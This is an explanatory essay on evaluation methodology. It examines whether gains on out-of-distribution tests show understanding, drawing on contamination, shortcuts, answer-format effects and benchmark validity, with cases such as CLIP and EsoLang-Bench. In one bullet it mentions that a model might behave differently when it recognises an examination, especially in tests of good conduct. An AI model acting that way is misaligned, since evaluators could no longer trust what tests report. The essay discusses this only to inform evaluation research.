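# What gains on out-of-distribution tests can and cannot show about what a model understands

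## What is being inferred when a model does better on new data?

In machine learning, generalization means giving right answers on cases outside the training material. A program that could only repeat answers it had already received would be of little use, so researchers routinely test for generalization. Many of them also argue that if a model improves on data unlike its training data, it must have learned a concept, a skill or a value rather than a narrow trick. This argument appears in work on mathematics, image recognition and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Its strength depends on exactly what the researcher infers and on what else could have raised the score.

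### Training, testing and comparing

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a program gives the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. Developers then usually train them further. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples suited to a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR),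 and the score can be as simple as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

Suppose a small company wants a language model that scales recipes. It should answer questions like "If pancakes for four take 250 grams of flour, how much do pancakes for ten take?" The company collects several thousand such questions, with answers, from one cookery website to fine-tune a model. The distribution is all the questions that the site's recipes give rise to, along with how often each kind occurs. It has many questions about cakes, few about stews, and far more doublings than multiplications by seven thirds. Before training, the engineers set aside 500 questions. The model never trains on these held-out items, but they come from the same distribution as the training questions.

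Held-out items support a modest inference very well. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out its logic. Write f(x) for the model's answer to question x, y for the right answer, and ℓ for a penalty that is 0 when the two match and 1 when they differ. The average penalty over n test items,

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

estimates the expected penalty on a fresh question from the same population. Three conditions are enough to make the estimate trustworthy: the test items are independent of the model (so nobody trained on them), they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are plenty of them.

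An out-of-distribution (OOD) test draws its cases from a different source or a different mix than the training data. The engineers might borrow 500 questions from a paint shop, such as how much blue pigment ten liters of a certain green need if four liters need 250 milliliters. Say the fine-tuned model gets 71% of these right. To estimate what it would have scored without training on the recipes, the engineers also test the same model before fine-tuning, which gets 52%. The OOD gain is the difference, 19 points. Some of that gain could come just from practice at giving short numerical replies, which a model trained equally long on recipes with scrambled answers would also have had. Measured against that model, the gain might be smaller.

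### Three claims in one result

Suppose the engineers write a paper. In the abstract, they report that training on recipes raised accuracy on paint questions by 19 points. In the discussion, they explain the gain by saying that the model learned to find the ratio between two quantities and multiply by it. In the conclusion, they say that the model understands proportion. These are three different claims, but the engineers ran no further experiments to support the second or third.

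The abstract supports a performance claim: the model will score about 71% on further paint questions from the same source, give or take four points with a test of this size. The discussion makes a mechanism claim, about how the model gets from question to answer. If it is true, the model should handle awkward ratios as well as easy ones, apart from slips of arithmetic. The conclusion makes an understanding claim, which is the broadest of the three. Someone who understands proportion can use it on map scales and exchange rates without further lessons, and also knows when it doesn't apply, for example that six shirts on a line don't take twice as long to dry as three.

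*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a working definition of understanding. It treats a concept as a set of rules for sorting cases, and an interpretation of the concept as a function that marks every relevant case as valid or invalid. Only one such function is correct, and to understand the concept is to have that one. A model therefore understands a concept if it applies the concept correctly in every relevant case, including unusual ones, and does not apply it elsewhere. Philosophers dispute whether correct behavior could ever be enough for understanding, and the definition does not settle that dispute.

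This definition helps explain why authors are tempted to infer a mechanism from test results and then infer understanding from the mechanism. No test covers every relevant case, so the engineers need some reason to expect success on the cases they left out. "It multiplies by the ratio" is only part of such a reason, because a model could compute ratios flawlessly and still apply them where they don't belong, such as to the drying time of the shirts.

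Examiners can test people with a few questions because, as Mancoridis and colleagues explain, human misunderstandings are few and orderly. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way each time, so a handful of good questions will expose the error. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do, which is an empirical matter and could easily be false. Older practice in machine learning was more cautious. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that nobody credited a program with understanding vision because it sorted X-ray images well.

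Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report results on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that scores on unseen data are now used to support claims about general abilities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, made such scores the norm in the late 1980s to hold researchers to narrow, checkable problems after years of grand promises about artificial intelligence. Some papers are more cautious. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) interprets its scores as observed performance and explicitly not as underlying competence, despite the word "understanding" in its title.

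### What a score has to do with an ability

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. Nobody can observe intelligence or conscientiousness directly, so anyone who tests for them must argue that the scores are evidence about the trait. That argument has to establish the test's construct validity, where the "construct" is whatever the test is meant to measure. For AI, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the benchmark's target.

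*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares rival theories of what the argument must contain. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl held in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a web of expected relations. For example, scores for reasoning should rise and fall with scores for working memory but have little to do with scores for social intelligence. Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, asked whether the evidence warrants a particular interpretation and use of the score. Denny Borsboom also required that the trait exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores, which comes close to a mechanism claim. Freiesleben recommends Cronbach and Meehl's approach and doubts that anyone can currently meet Borsboom's standard for language models, since research into their inner workings has mostly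 explained narrow behaviors.

Applied to the recipe model, that approach quickly raises some objections. Paint questions and recipe questions both involve one quantity that grows in step with another. None involves quantities that shrink as others grow, or that stay constant. Psychologists call this kind of gap construct underrepresentation, and a perfect score on such a test would leave much of "proportion" untested. The approach also requires that tests of the same skill agree when different people built them independently.

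Freiesleben and Zezulka order three inferences from a benchmark score by how bold they are. The first, which they call generalization, is to the expected score on more items from the same benchmark. Extrapolation is to performance on other benchmarks, and requires evidence that performance holds up across related problems and distributions. Conceptualization is to performance on the task in the abstract, and requires an argument that the questions, data and scoring rule represent that task properly. Each inference adds conditions to those of the one before. All three concern how well the model performs, so claims about the mechanism behind its performance need separate evidence.

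Benchmark papers often skip this work. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Results on even the better benchmarks can be overinterpreted. The reviewers judged GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they objected to extending its results from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

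### Equal scores, different models

Inferring a model's mechanism from its performance has a more specific weakness, which D'Amour and colleagues named in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out items. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters. All 50 scored about the same on the usual test, but their scores varied widely on deliberately corrupted photographs.

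Another of their examples is an epidemic. In a simple model of contagion, early case counts grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.25 a day if β = 0.5 and D = 4, and also if β = 0.35 and D = 10. No amount of early data can separate these two possibilities, yet about 15% of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair of values and about 36% with the second.

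Held-out items can leave it just as unclear which rule a trained model uses, and chance then determines the rule. Cleaner data will not always help. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* describes models that still behave inconsistently in use, even from one training run to the next, after developers have dealt with the familiar faults. An OOD test is worth running because it can separate models that a held-out test cannot. But the variation between training runs also makes a single OOD gain less impressive. If the company fine-tuned ten copies and their paint scores ranged from 50% to 75%, the 71% would partly reflect which copy the engineers happened to pick.

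### What else could have raised the score

Besides luck, at least five explanations could lie behind the 19 points.

- The intended rule: the model finds the ratio and multiplies.
- A shortcut that still works. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but is not what the task is about. If most recipe questions ask for double or half, a model can learn to double when the second number is larger and halve when it is smaller. If paint customers mostly want double or half as well, the trick survives the move.
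- Material already seen. The paint questions, or near copies, may have been on the internet during pretraining. The comparison model went through the same pretraining, so exposure alone gives no gain; the fine-tuning would have to make the stored answers easier to bring out.
- A change of answer format or effort. Perhaps the comparison model wrote "roughly two and a half times as much" where the scoring program wanted a number, or answered at once where the fine-tuned model works through the steps.
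- Recognition of the test. A model may behave differently when something marks the situation as an examination, a possibility that matters most for tests of good conduct.

Several of these can be true at once, each supplying part of the gain. They also occur in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical language model, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so most of a gain that looked like improved reasoning needed some other explanation.

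Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that the model had already seen the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer. On a benchmark newer than the model, its rate was zero. They then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. This is strong evidence that leaked problems contributed to the original gains, but there may be other causes. Some researchers point to a detail of the training algorithm that amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Others point to the model's general strength, having seen such gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Checking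 the Checkers* treats the question as open.

Answer format can distort a measured gain as much as exposure can. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, took models that other researchers had trained by RLVR on mathematics and tested them on multiple-choice questions from other fields. A program called an answer extractor usually finds the model's choice in the text and compares it with the key. Many extractors look first, or only, inside a typeset box, where mathematical training teaches models to put their answers. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, once with extractors from public code and once with one that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the running text. On 500 school science questions, one model gained 30.6 points over its version without RLVR when scored with the public extractors that read only the box, but 9.8 points with the fairer extractor. Across four pairs of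 models with about seven billion parameters each, 82% of the reported gain came from where the models put their answers. When other language models read a sample of the responses in place of the extractor, the figure was 77%.

Lyu paired the extractors with these benchmarks for the study, so the 82% does not estimate format's share of the gain in any published result. The share also varies by model, and format explained only about 2% of the gain for a pair of models with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe. Reinforcement learning also teaches more than format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that formatting changes dominated short training, with about 86% of the total strengthening of the model's internal features complete within 50 steps. When they trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient scoring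 rose from 0.300 to 0.408, a modest gain that they attribute to reasoning.

### How far a pass should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each competing explanation after a model passes a test. This is the explanation's probability before the test times the probability of a pass if that explanation were true, divided by the sum of these products over all the explanations. A pass favors an explanation only to the extent that a pass was more likely under that explanation than under its rivals.

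If we keep only three of the explanations for the recipe model, we can give them starting probabilities of 0.30 for the intended rule, 0.50 for the shortcut and 0.20 for prior exposure. These numbers are invented, but a reader who has seen many shortcuts might well start there. The probability of passing the paint test is 0.90 under the intended rule, 0.70 under the shortcut (since most customers want double or half) and 0.80 under prior exposure. Multiplying each by its starting probability gives 0.27, 0.35 and 0.16, which add up to 0.78. A pass therefore raises the probability of the intended rule from 0.30 to 0.27 / 0.78, or about 0.35, which is still below the shortcut's 0.45.

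Suppose the engineers now write new test questions themselves, using ratios such as seven to three, for which doubling gives the wrong answer. The probability of a pass is still 0.90 if the model uses the rule, but it is now 0.05 if the model uses the shortcut and 0.10 if it relies on exposure.

| Explanation | Before any test | After a pass on the paint test | After a pass on the redesigned test |
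|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Shortcut | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Prior exposure | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The intended rule predicts a pass equally strongly on both tests. A pass on the redesigned test is stronger evidence for the rule only because the rival explanations make a pass less likely there. The model could well have failed the redesigned test, since the probability of a pass was only 0.315 beforehand, against 0.78 on the paint test. A failure would have lowered the rule's probability from 0.30 to about 0.04. The conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. A skeptic who gave the rule 0.10, and split the rest between the rivals in the same proportion as before, would end at about 0.61 after a pass on the redesigned test and 0.12 after a pass on the paint test.

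The formula divides belief only among the explanations listed. Suppose we add a change of answer format, with a starting probability of 0.10 and a 0.90 probability of producing a pass even on the redesigned test, since fresh questions and odd ratios don't prevent it. The probability of the rule explanation then falls from 0.86 to 0.65. Removing that doubt requires a different repair, such as a second way of scoring.

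### Ten tests with one flaw

Researchers often respond to such worries by adding benchmarks. Suppose the company reports passes on ten OOD tests, with questions about topics such as concrete, cocktails and fertilizer, each as permissive as the paint test. If the results were independent, the probability of ten passes would be 0.90¹⁰ under the intended rule, 0.70¹⁰ under the shortcut and 0.80¹⁰ under exposure. The probability of the intended rule would then rise to about 0.75.

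But suppose one contractor wrote all ten tests from a single template. If doubling and halving work on one test, they work on all ten, so the probability of ten passes under the shortcut is 0.70, the same as for one pass. If the other explanations also pass all ten tests or none, ten results provide no more information than one, and the probability of the rule stays at 0.35.

Kearns suggests that many separate measurements of mathematical reasoning should improve the estimate by the law of large numbers, even if individual benchmarks have problems. That works for errors that differ between benchmarks, such as a wrong answer key in one and an ambiguous question in another, but averaging does not remove an error that all the benchmarks share. In Lyu's study, the trained models gained on three separate multiple-choice benchmarks, but format accounted for between 81% and 84% of the gain on each.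 Without that breakdown, the gains might have been taken as three confirmations that mathematical training carries over to other subjects. A fourth benchmark with the same extractors would probably have looked just as encouraging. Changing the extractor was far more informative. The same school science outputs that gave a gain of 30.6 points gave a gain of 1.0 with one public extractor that also reads letters in the text, and a loss of 1.8 with another.

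## How different from the training data is an out-of-distribution test?

Whether a shortcut that works on recipe questions also works on paint questions depends on what else changed with the source of the questions. A shortcut can still work on a test that is very different from the training data, yet fail after a much smaller change.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution has two parts: P(x), how often each kind of question x occurs, and P(y | x), how likely each answer y is to be right for that question.

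The simplest shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, changes the questions but not the rule for answering them. Suppose the website's recipes serve at most 12 people, and the engineers test the model on a canteen's recipes, which serve 400. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "diversity shift" when the test inputs come from a region that training never covered. In its illustration, the right answer is always cos(x₁) × cos(x₂), and the test points all lie inside a large hole in the training data.

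In a correlation shift, a feature that appeared with the right answer in training appears with it less often in the test, or appears with the wrong answer instead. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to label any animal on grass a cow. Testing it on photographs of cows on a beach would be a correlation shift.

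The third possibility is that the rule itself changes, which is often called concept shift. Suppose the company trains its model on American recipes and tests it on British ones. Two gallons of stock are 7.6 liters in an American kitchen and 9.1 in a British one, because the two countries define the gallon differently. A model that learned the American rule perfectly will get every such question wrong, so failing the test doesn't show that it relied on a shortcut. The model can pass only if something in the question indicates which gallon is meant.

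Correlation shift is the kind of distribution shift that reliably exposes a shortcut. Suppose we have three models that sort photographs into cows and camels. The first uses the animal's shape and is right 80% of the time, whatever the background. The second uses only the background, which matches the animal in 95% of the training photographs. The third uses the background for a random half of the photographs and the shape for the other half. We can calculate how accurate each model would be on different tests.

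| Model decides by | Held-out photographs | New source, matches in 90% | New source, matches in 50% | New source, matches in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shape or background, half each | 87.5% | 85% | 65% | 42.5% |
| Background | 95% | 90% | 50% | 5% |

On the new source where the background still matches in 90% of cases, the background model scores highest. A team that replaced the shape model with it could report an OOD gain of 10 points, and might well write that the new model better understood what a cow is. Only the last two columns show the problem. It is clearest in the last, where the model scores 5% when guessing would score 50%, which means the model is using a cue that now points to the wrong answer. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports an experiment in which models trained in the ordinary way on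 data with an extremely strong spurious correlation did worse than chance when the researchers flipped the correlation.

New inputs may also expose a shortcut, but only by luck. If the canteen rarely needs double or half of anything, the doubling trick fails there. Many benchmarks leave this to chance. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for spurious correlations, points to a collection of satellite images whose labels occur at different rates in Africa and elsewhere. The test images are new, taken several years after the training images, but nobody reversed the regional pattern. The range of shifts has also been rather narrow. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) recounts that measures of covariate and concept shift introduced with the image benchmark NICO++ showed this for earlier datasets.

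### Out of whose distribution?

Calling a test out-of-distribution requires knowing what the training data contained. This was feasible with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, nearly all of them photographs. Researchers could therefore build tests from the kinds of images it mostly lacked. ImageNet-Sketch has sketches of the same kinds of objects, and ImageNet-R has paintings, drawings and other renditions.

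Researchers kept using these tests on models trained on data other than the training set the tests were designed around. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions from 400 million captioned images from the web. It classifies a new image by choosing among captions such as "a photo of a dog". The web has many sketches, so CLIP's training data probably did too. This may help explain why CLIP did far better on sketches than models trained on ImageNet, a result that many researchers took as a sign of robust generalization.

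Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched for test images in LAION-400M, a public web collection on which others had trained a version of CLIP. They found near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches rose with their similarity to its training data, from about 35% for those with no close counterpart to as much as 69% for those with a duplicate.

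This correlation could have other causes, so the researchers removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was even closer to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left the collection no closer to the test than ImageNet is. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14%. The similar images therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage.

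The deletion removed web sketches that closely resembled a test sketch, but the researchers pointed out that a great many other sketches stayed in the training data. They did not try to remove them all because they couldn't say exactly what counts as a sketch. For example, it was unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug in a photograph should count.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used texture to separate natural images from renditions. They labeled 19,000 web images by hand, as natural if fine texture survived, as renditions if the texture was flat or simplified, and as ambiguous otherwise. They trained classifiers on these labels and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images accepted for a category belonged there. They found that at least 6.4% of the images remaining after the 2023 study's deletions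 for all its tests were renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and tested it on cleaned-up collections of photographs and renditions.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

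The middle row matters because renditions are not the only difference between the random sample and the natural images. The random sample also has a large share of ambiguous images, which the strict classifiers had filtered out. Swapping in renditions alone restored the lost accuracy, so the renditions explain the recovery.

The 2023 result shows that CLIP can recognize a sketch without a near copy of it in the training data, but the 2024 result shows that CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on sketches when it trains without any drawings. A plausible reading of both is that CLIP can combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about drawing from sketches of other things. The 2023 paper raised this possibility and left it open. This would be real generalization, but to a new combination of familiar parts rather than to an unfamiliar style. Models trained without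 drawings still transfer something from photographs to sketches, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance with this many categories. The 2024 models were small by current standards, although the relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million.

Outsiders can't run either experiment on a closed language model, because they have neither its training data nor the means to retrain it. Open data would help only partly. A search for copies of test questions misses semantic duplicates, which put the same problem in other words, and even a search for every kind of duplicate misses material that only shares the test's style. The strongest claim available is usually narrower than "out-of-distribution". An example that someone could check is "trained on no drawings, as far as a 98% precise classifier can tell".

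Similar doubts now apply to the standard image benchmarks. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured the distance between their supposedly different domains, found them poorly separated, and suggested that contamination may partly explain why large models score well on the benchmarks. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines whether scores are rising because of better fine-tuning methods or only because of stronger pretraining. Comparing fine-tuning methods on models with the same pretraining would separate the two causes.

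### When ordinary accuracy predicts the OOD score

The 14% that served as the benchmark for CLIP on sketches came from a regularity in how image models behave. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many designs, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on ordinary held-out items along one axis and OOD accuracy along the other. On many benchmarks the points fell almost exactly on a line:

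Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy).

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on this scale. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Training a model longer, giving it more data of the same kind or changing its settings moved it along the line but rarely off it.

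If the line had a = −0.5 and b = 1, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy would be expected to get 69% on the OOD test, and one with 97.7% would be expected to get 93.3%. A paper could report a 24-point OOD gain for the better model even though that gain is exactly what its ordinary accuracy would predict. The gain is useful to anyone who wants to deploy the model, but it gives no reason to think that the model learned a different kind of rule from its predecessors. How far the model lies above the line is more informative about that.

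One exception to the pattern is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from breast cancer patients. Models trained on images from some hospitals must spot tumors in images from another, where the staining and imaging differ. Miller and colleagues found that models scoring 95% on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

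Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark probably can't detect reliance on spurious features if its out-of-distribution accuracy rises in a strong straight line with ordinary accuracy. The test data in such a benchmark don't include the shifts that would cause this reliance to lower accuracy. If they are right, the straight lines are not good evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare.

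The cow and camel table shows why. As the models rely more on the background, their accuracy rises both on held-out photographs and on the test where the background matches in 90% of cases, so plotting one against the other gives a rising line. On the test where the background matches in 5% of cases, accuracy falls from 80% to 5% and the line slopes down. If relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy on an OOD test, higher ordinary accuracy should no longer go with higher OOD accuracy. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a theoretical version of this condition, in which the misleading correlation has to reverse in the test, or at least become weak enough relative to the noise.

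Salaudeen and colleagues note that ordinary training, which minimizes average error on the training data, often gets the best OOD accuracy on popular benchmarks, even though researchers have designed many methods to avoid spurious correlations. The argument above also explains this result. If shortcuts don't lower accuracy on those benchmarks, a method that avoids them gains nothing there and may lose accuracy by giving up a useful cue.

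A rising line is not conclusive, though, at least in the cow example. Suppose every model uses the background for half the photographs, and the models differ only in how well they judge shape. A model that judges shape correctly 70% of the time scores 82.5% on held-out photographs and 37.5% on the reversed test. One that judges it correctly 90% of the time scores 92.5% and 47.5%. The line rises even though using the background greatly lowers scores on the reversed test, and only the low scores reveal the problem. The inference therefore requires models that differ in how much they use the shortcut. Label quality also matters. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that ordinary and OOD accuracy rose together on colored digits when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. On satellite images with wrong labels, the reversal disappeared if training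 stopped before the models had fitted every label.

The lines also don't show that harmful shortcuts are rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that pooling alone can produce a line. An OOD test usually mixes many sorts of cases, and average accuracy can rise steadily while accuracy on some of them does not. Their search method, OODSelect, finds groups of test cases where the line does not hold. A search for exceptions will usually find some, but the researchers describe these groups as semantically coherent, which is evidence of a real weakness rather than a statistical accident.

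### Does success on one OOD test predict success on another?

If a model succeeds on one OOD test by using a rule that applies everywhere, it should do well on other OOD tests too. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For instance, "A chef is peeling carrots" implies "Someone is preparing food", but not "The chef is tired".

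They used eight datasets for this task and two families of language models, Meta's OPT and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on either SNLI or MNLI, two large, similar datasets, and tested it on the other seven at many points during training.

Comparing the raw scores would have been misleading, since a model that is getting better at the task in general will improve on most tests at once. The researchers wanted to know whether anything more than that linked two OOD tests. Let sₜ be the accuracy on the training dataset's own test at point t, and sₜ(d) the accuracy on OOD dataset d. They fitted a smooth curve f_d that predicts the second from the first, and took the difference:

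eₜ(d) = sₜ(d) − f_d(sₜ).

If the curve predicts 70% on a dataset at some point in training and the model gets 74%, the difference is +4 points. The partial correlation between two OOD datasets is then the ordinary correlation between their differences over the whole of training:

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e(d₁), e(d₂)).

A value near 1 means that whenever the model does better than expected on one dataset, it also does better than expected on the other. A negative value means that when it does better than expected on one, it tends to do worse than expected on the other.

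They found no stable trend. A pair of datasets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and these differences followed no pattern by model size or training dataset. The accuracies themselves were just as uneven. OPT with 30 billion parameters, trained on SNLI, got 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, so relying on overlapping words doesn't help. Someone who tested the model only on MNLI would have had good reason to think it had learned inference.

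The choice of test could reverse a comparison between models. After training on SNLI, the 30-billion-parameter OPT scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 on SciTail, a set of science questions (76.8% to 60.7%), but lower on PAWS (49.7% to 69.6%).

These results come from small fine-tunes of older models on a single task. The accuracies above are averages over three runs, each trained on just 128 examples, and other experiments used 64 or 32. With so few runs, some of the inconsistency in the partial correlations could be noise. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. The partial correlations cover only changes during a single model's training, so they don't show whether models that are better overall are better on all the tests. The failure on PAWS doesn't depend on any of this, and it shows that this model's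 success on one new dataset was a poor guide to its performance on another.

### A shift made on purpose

Most OOD tests use whatever other data already existed, but *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) was designed for the purpose. It asks models to solve 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, in five esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. Each language can express any computation that Python can, so the problems remain solvable. In May 2026, GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

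In the first version of *EsoLang-Bench*, from March 2026, the best model solved 3.8% of the problems overall. In the revised results from May, top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but the best score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter. The models had the documentation for each language, and three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

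A month later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported very different results. The models worked as agents that could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem. The study left out one of the five languages because its interpreter was too slow. On the other four, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% at the same effort setting as before, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

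The logs show that the strongest agents often avoided writing directly in Brainfuck or in Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. Instead, they wrote Python programs to generate the code, tested the output and fixed the Python. This turned an unfamiliar task into one much closer to their training. When the researchers forbade this method, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. Other familiar languages, such as JavaScript, worked about as well as Python for GPT-5.4.

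That ability is valuable, and the performance claim holds for anyone who needs working Brainfuck programs. A reader might also infer from the 99.7% score that the model can think fluently in Brainfuck, but that claim about mechanism does not hold. Low scores need the same care. These languages are hard by design as well as rare, so the drop from 100% to 11.2% reflects both difficulty and unfamiliarity. Sharma and colleagues decline to claim that the languages are formally out-of-distribution, because they can't inspect the training data of closed models.

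The designed shift to the four esoteric languages separated agents that scored similarly on a more popular test. Six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real Python projects, but between 11.3% and 99.7% on the esoteric languages.

A gap between two models that appears on real work but not on benchmarks would be harder to interpret, because more than one thing changes. Suppose two models tie on a set of benchmarks, but one scores far higher when an employer grades their work by hand. Both the tasks and the standard for a good answer are new, and we can't tell from the scores alone which change caused the gap.

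## Had the model already seen the answers?

The paint questions are new to the recipe model only if its pretraining text contained nothing equivalent. Nobody has read all of that text, and the engineers may not have access to it. This makes it hard to rule out contamination, which is the presence of test items or their equivalents in training data. Equivalents are harder to find the less they resemble the test items.

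### Duplicates that share no wording

An exact duplicate repeats a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A near duplicate changes a few words or numbers. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in different words or another form, such as a different programming language.

One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) matched it with an exercise from the training data of Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The training exercise is to find the largest sum of any run of neighboring numbers in a list.

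We can see the connection by replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1. The string 1100010 becomes −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, +1. The sum over any stretch is then the number of 0s minus the number of 1s, so the answer to the test item is the largest such sum, which is 3 here. Both reference solutions go through the sequence once, keep a running total, and start again when the earlier numbers would only lower it.

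Developers usually filter their training data by matching strings. The GPT-3 filter looked for 13 words in a row that also occurred in a test item, and the GPT-4 filter looked for 50 shared characters. The two task descriptions in the MBPP pair share no run of words longer than "write a function". A filter strict enough to catch a match that short would remove a large share of programming exercises.

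Readers may disagree about whether this pair should count as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. But a model that knows the running-total method still has to think of turning the digits into +1 and −1, which some readers would call the hard part.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The study used Olmo 3 because its developers published its training data. The researchers took a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a language model to turn each piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

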